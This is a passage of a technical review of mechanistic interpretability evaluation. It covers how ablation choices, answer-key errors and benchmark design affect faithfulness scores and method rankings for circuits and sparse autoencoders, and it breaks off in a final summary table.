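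Miller and colleagues therefore base the choice of ablation method on the question being asked. Someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name should use zero ablation, while someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 picks the right name should use mean ablation.

### Scores for published circuits

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list. A researcher also has to decide how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to ablate at every token position or only some. The last two choices are whether to ablate the circuit or everything else, and whether to remove the original signal or restore it during a run on a different prompt. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

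Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Its discoverers had obtained their score of 87% of the logit difference by replacing whole components with averages, leaving the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. But they had described the circuit in terms of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits that description better, the median score rose well above 100%. This means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than GPT-2 does, so it is probably missing something that reduces this separation in the full model. Other combinations of choices produced scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

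Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The circuit's discoverers averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher scores.

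The average also hides large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit that scored 150% on half the prompts and 24% on the rest would average 87% without reproducing the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

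Resampling had a drastic effect on a circuit that helps a model called Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and that is roughly what the model managed when Miller and colleagues replaced everything with averages. With resampling, both the fully ablated model and the circuit were right 0% of the time. The replacement prompts always named a player of a different sport, so the replaced signals pointed to a wrong answer. (The circuit's discoverers had wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task requires, so the low score doesn't refute them.)

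A faithfulness score is still meaningful when the ablation is stated, because it measures how the circuit behaves when the rest of the network receives the ablation's values. But 87% is not the share of GPT-2's mechanism that the researchers have understood, and it can't be compared with 87% from a study that made different choices. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* with software that reports six kinds of check instead of a single score.

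### Choosing the worse of two circuits

A score that depends on the ablation could still be useful if it ranks circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this on four tasks in pretrained models (IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms) and ten tasks from InterpBench. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit is expected to preserve more behaviour.

They computed each circuit's faithfulness, F, on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured its held-out behaviour, Q, which is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including wrong answers. (For Greater-Than, they counted any year ending that was high enough.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better held-out behaviour has the lower faithfulness score:

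```
Q(better) > Q(worse)   but   F(better) < F(worse)
```

In the first experiment, they made the candidate circuits themselves, so that no search method could be at fault. For each task, they replaced between one part and three quarters of the parts in the published or known circuit with parts from outside it. Scoring these edited circuits with resampling produced misranked pairs in all 14 tasks, at a rate of 4.4–7.8% in the pretrained models and 0.7–16.3% in InterpBench.

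On Greater-Than, resampling misranked 4.4% of circuit pairs, mean ablation 6.2% and zero ablation 53.4%, so choosing by the zero-ablation score was worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on held-out prompts.

With InterpBench, the comparison can include the known circuit. In one of its tasks, zero ablation scored an edited circuit higher than the known one in 129 of 180 comparisons, even though those edited circuits were on average 61 points worse. This may be partly because InterpBench's strict training did not cover zero ablation.

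In the second experiment, the candidates came from four search methods: edge attribution patching (EAP), its variant with integrated gradients, ACDC, and the version of subnetwork probing that selects connections. Each method ran 30 times per task. The table shows the share of misranked pairs in the four pretrained-model tasks. The last column shows how much worse the higher-scoring circuit was, on average, in pairs misranked with resampling.

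| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Most of the losses behind the 13.2–24.4% range for resampling are small, so the range is less alarming than it looks. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, one percentage point is only three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Some of these pairs would probably change order with a different set of test prompts. EAP with integrated gradients has the highest rate, but many of its circuits were almost equally good, averaging 99.7% on Greater-Than, for example. Someone who picked among them by faithfulness would often pick wrongly but lose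 very little.

Among the edited circuits in the pretrained models, 65% of zero ablation's misrankings led to a loss of at least five points, compared with 12% of resampling's. Sampling error can't explain losses of that size.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. Among circuits discovered in the pretrained models, the worse circuit scored higher on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. All three measures were computed from the same ablated runs, so their agreement is weak evidence. Several checks are more informative if they use different interventions.

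### Restoring the signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs are replacements. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it contains more of what the model uses.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits that differed by at least half a point in held-out behaviour and stayed misranked on the held-out prompts. For each pair, they left both circuits unchanged but restored the full model's original signals on some of the ablated connections. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same set corrected the order on both groups of prompts. They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked with resampling. In 60 cases, restoring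 about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, which typically meant restoring the missing inputs of a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the misrankings, because nothing else changed. But 50 attempts is a generous search, so to judge how specific the effect is, we would need to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. If it does so about as often, the result mainly shows that these rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal can give a circuit information it would not have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

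### Better by what standard?

Geng and colleagues also use an intervention to judge which circuit is better, measuring held-out behaviour with resampling throughout. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling give different results about which circuits are good, but it doesn't by itself show that resampling is right.

Some evidence supports this standard. The known InterpBench circuits scored high, and the published IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99% of held-out answers. Swapping more of the IOI circuit's parts for others steadily lowered the agreement, to 48% when three quarters were different. These results would be unlikely if the measure were unrelated to the mechanism.

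The docstring task is an exception. The published circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and the circuits from three of the four search methods did slightly better on average, with the highest at 37%, so even the best usually failed. The ablation method may be partly responsible, since Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit did much better when they replaced the other connections with averages instead of resampling them from another prompt. The 34% score alone doesn't show whether the circuit is missing a large part of the mechanism or resampling is a poor way to test it.

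Geng and colleagues say that matching the model's outputs doesn't prove that a circuit is the model's actual mechanism. Their result concerns only behaviour, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who selects circuits by faithfulness, because a correct circuit should at least reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Many explanations with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a circuit with a perfect score under an agreed ablation would be the only such circuit. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

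Of all the possible circuits, each run on its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly. Interpreting every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the rest of the circuit, gave an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

For example, suppose a single neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. The activations don't determine the cut-off, so both interpretations are possible unless one conflicts with what later neurons do.

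Méloux and colleagues also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", and in other ways. They chose two algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, testing each candidate with interchange interventions. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm. By this standard, the same small network carries out two different algorithms in many places.

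Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network then had fewer neurons available for each gate.

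These counts exaggerate the variety, because a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a second circuit. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it provides little evidence for ruling out a wrong explanation, whereas a language task can supply thousands of prompts. But language models also have far more components that can be combined into circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why, and that seems fair.

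Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in the experiments. One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, that may be enough.

That is a good answer as long as the explanations agree. Two circuits with perfect scores are known to agree only on the inputs and interventions tested so far. If they make different predictions about a new input, at most one is right, and running the network on that input will show which, if either. Non-uniqueness is then a reason to keep testing rather than to give up. It becomes an obstacle when researchers can't find or produce inputs on which the explanations differ.

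### When the mapping supplies the algorithm

To test by intervention whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They choose this mapping beforehand when they plant a circuit, but they have to find it in an ordinary network, and a flexible enough mapping can make the test trivial to pass.

Philosophers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in the right order. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the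 computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this precise with causal abstraction, which requires matching interventions to have the same effect in the system and the computation. They add that one still has to decide which mappings to allow.

One of their examples shows why. A circuit receives four bits. B₁ records whether the first two are equal, B₂ records whether the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. In another system, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four bits and the output copies it. D₁ records whether the first two bits are equal, but nothing uses it. This second system never combines two intermediate results. But we can map it to the first by defining

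```
B₁ = D₁
B₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, otherwise 0
```

Suppose the first two bits are equal and the last two are not. Then B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the output is 0. If we change B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 0, the circuit's output should become 1. In the second system, D₁ becomes 0, and the only way to keep B₂ at 0 is to change D₂ to 1. The output copies D₂, so it also becomes 1, as predicted. The system passes the test only because the mapping implements the change to B₁ by also rewriting the answer stored in D₂. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that such agreement doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

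Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. The proof also assumes that the number of possible inputs is countable, that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These conditions are mild for a language model.

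The proof assumes that the activations identify the input and that every output can be produced by some activation. A complex enough mapping can then compute from the activations what the algorithm would output after a swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that output. The mapping therefore contains the algorithm, and the network only has to read out the result.

Sutter and colleagues trained such mappings to test whether the ones proven to exist can be found in practice. They used distributed alignment search, which learns to translate activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, and translates the result back. They tested a simple algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a complex mapping, language models with random weights reached nearly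 100% interchange accuracy, even though they can't do the task.

These mappings worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorised the training examples. But their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A real account of how a model handles names should work for any name. Also testing a mapping on a different kind of input catches at least some of the empty ones.

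### Restricting the mapping

The more common reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. This rules out the trick with D₁ and D₂. If we write 1 for true and −1 for false, then B₂ = D₁ × D₂, and a linear mapping can't multiply two activations. For the same reason, a linear probe couldn't find disc colours in Othello-GPT.

The experiments support this reply. With linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues found that alignment with the IOI algorithm improved roughly as the model learned the task, and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear mappings also scored differently across layers, which suggests where the network stores intermediate results. Complex mappings scored almost perfectly in every layer, so they gave no information about location.

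Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some information is stored in other ways. If a linear search fails, the algorithm may be absent, or the network may store the algorithm's variables in a form the search can't detect. The same test can't distinguish these cases because it assumes linear storage. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for IOI but say they can't justify the preference formally, and they recommend deciding case by case. They also note that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these mappings may partly learn the task themselves.

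*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show another way linear mappings can go wrong. In it, a model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are" is given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Nothing reads this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. We can still make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

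Suppose the neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, while the model's direction for grammatical number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" then has coordinates (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1). A linear mapping can define a new direction halfway between the two axes. If we replace only the part of "the man" that lies along this direction with the same part of "the woman", "the man" moves by (3, 3) to (0, 2). Its second coordinate is now well above zero, so the model writes "are". The verb changed because the swap turned a difference in gender, which the model ignores, into a change along the number direction, which it uses.

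Testing on ordinary sentences would expose this mistake, since the model still writes "the woman is" when nobody intervenes, but it would miss a false account that gives the right answers on unedited inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search finds such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct account, even when the mapping is simple.

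### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should write such assumptions down. They borrow the idea of identification from economics, where a study that makes a causal claim is expected to state the conditions under which its data would support it. Researchers running a patching experiment have to assume, among other things, that the circuit covers every route by which the model produces the behaviour, and that ablation doesn't activate normally dormant routes. In an alignment search, they also have to assume that the optimiser finds a real correspondence instead of creating one. Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a high score shows what happened after an intervention but doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is the reason.

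Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers, including those that introduced the IOI circuit and ACDC. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true for the claim to hold. In a set of 30 papers, two people again found no such section. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

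The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not see sections in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). The smaller audit considered the main texts, but one person coded it, and the papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say their argument doesn't depend on how common the omission is.

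They are also somewhat unfair to the IOI study when they write that it never addressed the possibility of parallel routes. Its work on backup heads and its completeness tests did address this, without labeling it an assumption. This suggests that the test matters more than a heading for assumptions, which would mainly make the test easier to find.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim. They also want it to name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They anticipate the objections that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, that formal rules are premature, and that authors would fill the new section with standard phrases. The last objection is the most serious, because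 readers learn nothing new from a sentence like "We assume that the circuit is complete."

The discoverers of the docstring circuit tested it by replacing whole components with values from other prompts. A useful disclosure would state that choice, explain which part of the task it leaves out, and also report the scores for single connections and for averages. Readers would then have learned from the original paper how much the result depended on the ablation, without waiting for Miller and colleagues to repeat the experiment.

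## How errors in an answer key change the ranking of methods

People mostly use answer keys to choose between methods, and a flawed key is good enough for that if it ranks them correctly. Whether the ranking is correct depends on how many errors the key contains, but even more on whether some of the methods make those same errors.

### Random errors

Suppose a fraction *a* of the connections a key lists as used are really unused, and a fraction *b* of those it lists as unused are really used. Let *A* be a method's true AUROC, the chance that a used connection scores higher than an unused one. Assume the errors have nothing to do with the method's scores. A pair drawn from the flawed key, with one connection listed as used and one listed as unused, falls into one of four cases, depending on whether each label is correct.

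| Label "used" | Label "unused" | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| wrong | right | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| right | wrong | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| wrong | wrong | ab | 1 − A |

In the two middle cases, both connections are really of the same kind, so either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

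```
expected AUROC = 1/2 + (1 − a − b) × (A − 1/2)
```

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved, for classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, that random label errors shrink the gap between methods' expected AUROCs but keep their order as long as a + b is below 1. Here a is the share of items labelled positive that are really negative, and b is the share of items labelled negative that are really positive. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, methods with true AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.8 would be expected to get 0.78 and 0.71. When a + b is exactly 1, every method would be expected to get 0.5.

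The formula gives only an average. If a key lists just three connections, as the keys for some planted circuits do, one wrong label makes a = 1/3, and which method it hurts depends on chance. Smaller differences between methods are also harder to distinguish from chance. When a + b is 0.5, the differences halve, and detecting them takes roughly four times as many test cases.

Because a circuit contains only a small share of a model's connections, omitting a connection from the answer key affects AUROC much less than wrongly listing one. The experts' key for indirect object identification (IOI) lists 1,041 of roughly 33,000 connections in GPT-2 small. If 200 of those were wrong, they would make up 19% of the key, and a true AUROC of 0.9 would fall to 0.82. If the experts had instead overlooked 200 connections, these would make up only 0.6% of the unlisted connections, and the score would still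 round to 0.90.

Errors in the answer key can change how F1 ranks methods. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections and the key omits a random half of them. One method returns 60 connections, all of them in the circuit. Another returns 160, including all 100 in the circuit.

| Method | F1 against the true circuit | F1 against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Generous | 0.77 | 0.48 |

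Errors in the key make 50 of the generous method's correct connections look wrong, compared with 30 of the cautious method's, which is enough to reverse the two methods' ranking. Menon and colleagues present evidence that AUROC and balanced error (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) are essentially the only measures that preserve rankings when label errors are random.

### Errors that a method shares with the key

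Now suppose the key omits 20 of the 100 connections because patching misses them. Patching may miss them because they carry information that the original and replacement prompts share. Method P uses patching and returns the 80 listed connections. Method G works differently and returns all 100.

| Method | Precision, key | Recall, key | F1, key | Precision, truth | Recall, truth | F1, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
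| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| G | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the key, the worse method gets a perfect score, and the better one gets exactly the score that the worse one deserves.

Scoring with AUROC doesn't prevent the reversal. If the network has another 1,000 connections that it doesn't use, and each method gives 1 to the connections it returns and 0 to the rest, P scores 1.00 against the key and G scores 0.99, although their true scores are 0.90 and 1.00. Because b is only 0.02 here, the same number of random omissions from the key would have preserved the correct order, with scores of about 0.89 for P and 0.99 for G.

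P can outscore G even if P and the key don't miss exactly the same connections. Suppose P still finds 80 of the 100, and k of the 20 it misses are also missing from the key. Its F1 against the key is then (60 + k)/80, which overtakes G's once k reaches 12. By chance, k would be about 4. Measuring this overlap requires knowing the true circuit, but researchers can look for signs of it by scoring the same methods against a second key made in a different way.

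*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives guarantees for labels whose error rate varies from item to item, but only under extra conditions, one of which is that the two error rates add up to less than 1 for every item. In the example, the 20 connections that patching misses are always mislabelled, so they break this condition even though the average error rate is tiny. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable AUROC from imperfect labels, but it doesn't cover arbitrary errors of this kind either, and it leaves F1 to future work.

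### A known circuit and interventions in one benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored the same circuit-finding methods both against a known circuit and by intervention. The known circuit was a simplified IOI circuit that they planted in a small six-layer transformer using InterpBench's training method. The intervention tests covered eleven combinations of model and task. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks were IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

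Each prompt has a fixed counterpart, usually with a different right answer. To test a circuit, they give everything outside it the values from the counterpart. If m is the logit difference between the two answers, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with everything replaced, then

```
f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )
```

They calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If f were 0.6 over half the range of sizes and 1.4 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for circuits that matched the model exactly, but CMD would be 0.4 rather than 0.

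Both areas give little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 5% cover only a twentieth of the range. A method could find nothing useful at those sizes and still have a CMD below 0.1. The median planted circuit in Tan and colleagues' tests contained 5.7% of its network's connections, so CMD is least sensitive near the size that matters most when a method has to match an answer key.

The table compares AUROC on the planted circuit with CMD on IOI in two of the models. Exact edge patching makes every replacement, whereas edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each replacement's effect. The two variants of EAP with integrated gradients take steps between two prompts, one at each layer's activations and the other at the network's input.

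| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimised replacement values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learns which connections to keep) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from the counterpart | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
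| EAP, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node patching, plain gradients | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact edge patching is the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit, where it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, because the method is slow, they may have run it on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. But too few examples should push an AUROC towards 0.5, and this one was 0.28, so the method must have systematically given the circuit's connections low scores. This could happen if some of them had negative effects and the ranking put those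 last, but the published results don't show whether it did.

Changing the language model can reorder the methods about as much as changing the source of ground truth. Across the ten methods other than random scores, the planted-circuit ranking has a rank correlation of about zero with the intervention ranking on GPT-2, but 0.65 with the intervention ranking on Qwen. The two intervention rankings have a correlation of 0.47 with each other. Ten methods are too few for precise correlations, and the GPT-2 result alone doesn't show that the known circuit and the interventions disagree.

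The planted column also comes from one network with one circuit. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, so differences among scores from 0.71 to 0.81 may not mean much.

The three plain versions of EAP provide better evidence that the test itself affects the ranking, because they differ only in their replacement values. On the planted circuit, the version that takes these values from the counterpart prompt comes last by a small margin. In the intervention tests, which also use values from the counterpart, that version beats the one with mean ablation in all eleven combinations of model and task, often by a lot (0.03 to 0.29 on GPT-2).

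Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the search resembles the test. They also suggest that the result may be legitimate because the counterpart defines the task. Miller and colleagues similarly tie the choice of ablation to the question being asked. If the counterpart does define the task, the ranking holds only for that task.

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* concludes that EAP with integrated gradients at the inputs is best on average by CPR and CMD, but five methods beat it on the planted circuit. CPR and CMD can also give opposite results. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the two node patching methods rank first and second by CPR, but by CMD they beat only information flow routes and random scores. CPR rewards a circuit for exceeding the full model's preference for the right answer, so it suits finding components that help with a task. CMD is better for explaining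 what the model does.

Later work has relied on the intervention scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training data. Several of the new methods matched or slightly beat the older ones, but none has a published score on the planted circuit. One new method, which removes whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen, another large change that the source of ground truth can't explain.

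### Supervised alignment and SAE features

The second half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In 17 + 25, for instance, the ones digits add up to 12, so a 1 carries over to the tens. If we swap in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, a model that uses the usual algorithm should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is interchange accuracy, the percentage of swaps that succeed.

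Distributed alignment search learns new directions in the activations, using the algorithm as supervision. The alternatives learn which features to select from an existing set, such as neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the entries of public SAEs. The table gives three of the results, averaged over layers.

| Features | Continent of a city, Gemma | Position of the right answer, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
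|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 66 | 63 | 47 |
| Principal components | 63 | 52 | 37 |
| SAE entries | 64 | 51 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 48 | 44 | 35 |

SAE entries scored between 1 and 14 points lower than neurons in all 16 comparisons. The advantage of alignment search is less informative, because the method creates its directions by training on the same kind of swap that the test uses. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough search of this kind can succeed without finding anything real. That objection doesn't explain why SAE entries scored lower than neurons, because the selection of both used the same training objective, and any bias towards that objective should have helped both.

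The SAEs have one disadvantage in this test. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its original value during a swap, so the swap can't transfer information the SAE missed. That is a shortcoming for anyone who wants to edit a model with SAE entries, but it also means the low scores don't show whether the entries are poor or just incomplete.

The arithmetic results include a smaller version of the reversal problem. Alignment search appeared to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when the researchers used prompts that changed the carry and kept other parts of the sum fixed. But the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did on those prompts, and the apparent success disappeared with randomly chosen prompts. A method that had found the tens digit instead of the carry would have passed the first test and scored well in a ranking based on that test alone.

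### Testing the scores against synthetic truth

Most comparisons of SAEs use SAEBench, a standard set of tests run on language models, whose true features nobody knows. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests.

Two of the metrics delete SAE entries and measure the effect on probes. Suppose a probe learns to recognise doctors from texts in which every doctor is a man. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes the entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains probes for several professions, deletes the entries that matter most to one of them, and checks whether that profession's probe loses more accuracy than the others.

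Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench's synthetic activations, whose true features are known, and built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests for them. Probing used 1, 4 or 16 entries, while SCR and TPP deleted 10, 100 or 500. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones.

| Test | Fewest entries | More | Most |
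|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When 500 entries are deleted, choosing by SCR would usually mean choosing the worse SAE. Even with the standard ten, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one or two entries for gender, so deleting ten also removes several unrelated ones. Deleting ten does less damage to an SAE that spreads gender over ten entries.

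TPP has a different fault. Chanin repeated the experiment with rare features that the SAEs were too small to include, for which a good test should show no correlation. TPP's correlations for these features were 0.42, 0.75 and 0.71, higher than for the features the SAEs could learn. On SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, scores on both SCR and TPP with 500 entries fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

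Probing is the most reliable test, but it has two weaknesses. With 16 entries, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. It also doesn't measure the decoder, which is half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each entry was active on the same texts as before but wrote another entry's direction. The probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The fault did show up in causal editing, which fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and even in the discredited SCR, which fell from 0.21 to zero.

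Failures on synthetic data are more convincing than successes. This applies to probing as well as to SAEs, so probing's good result only weakly supports using it on a real model.

Random variation between runs is a separate problem. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE to find how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to establish a difference. The threshold was 0.008 for a probing test with 113 datasets. For TPP with 50 deleted entries, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

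### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries, to fix a fault called absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-entry SAE had one entry that was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". A 1,000-entry SAE had a separate entry for "Lily", and its general entry for female words was not active on that name, so anyone using the general entry to find female characters would miss Lily.

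On synthetic data with a tree of general and specific features, a standard SAE had this fault, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did better than standard ones at probing and at erasing chosen concepts, but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. The probing result is more trustworthy than the erasure result, which needs a better test because erasure is what SCR and TPP are supposed to measure.

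On board games, the same work found no significant differences between five designs. This may be because a list of squares has no hierarchy for a Matryoshka SAE to preserve, whereas "comma" falls under "punctuation mark". If so, the two kinds of labels measure different abilities, and neither result is wrong.

But a hierarchy doesn't guarantee Matryoshka SAEs an advantage. SynthSAEBench has a hierarchy, and they ranked first of five designs when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them on it, but last of four when Korznikov and colleagues did.

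Smaller differences are even harder to detect. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four nested levels, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine other scores, each starting point gave a different winner. The rankings from different scores were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a group of SAEs that differed more. A researcher who trained each version once could report a clear winner that would not hold up with another starting point.

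### Rankings by source

| Ground truth | Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Two Tracr circuits, with the key and methods using the same ablation (Miller and colleagues) | ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring tie |
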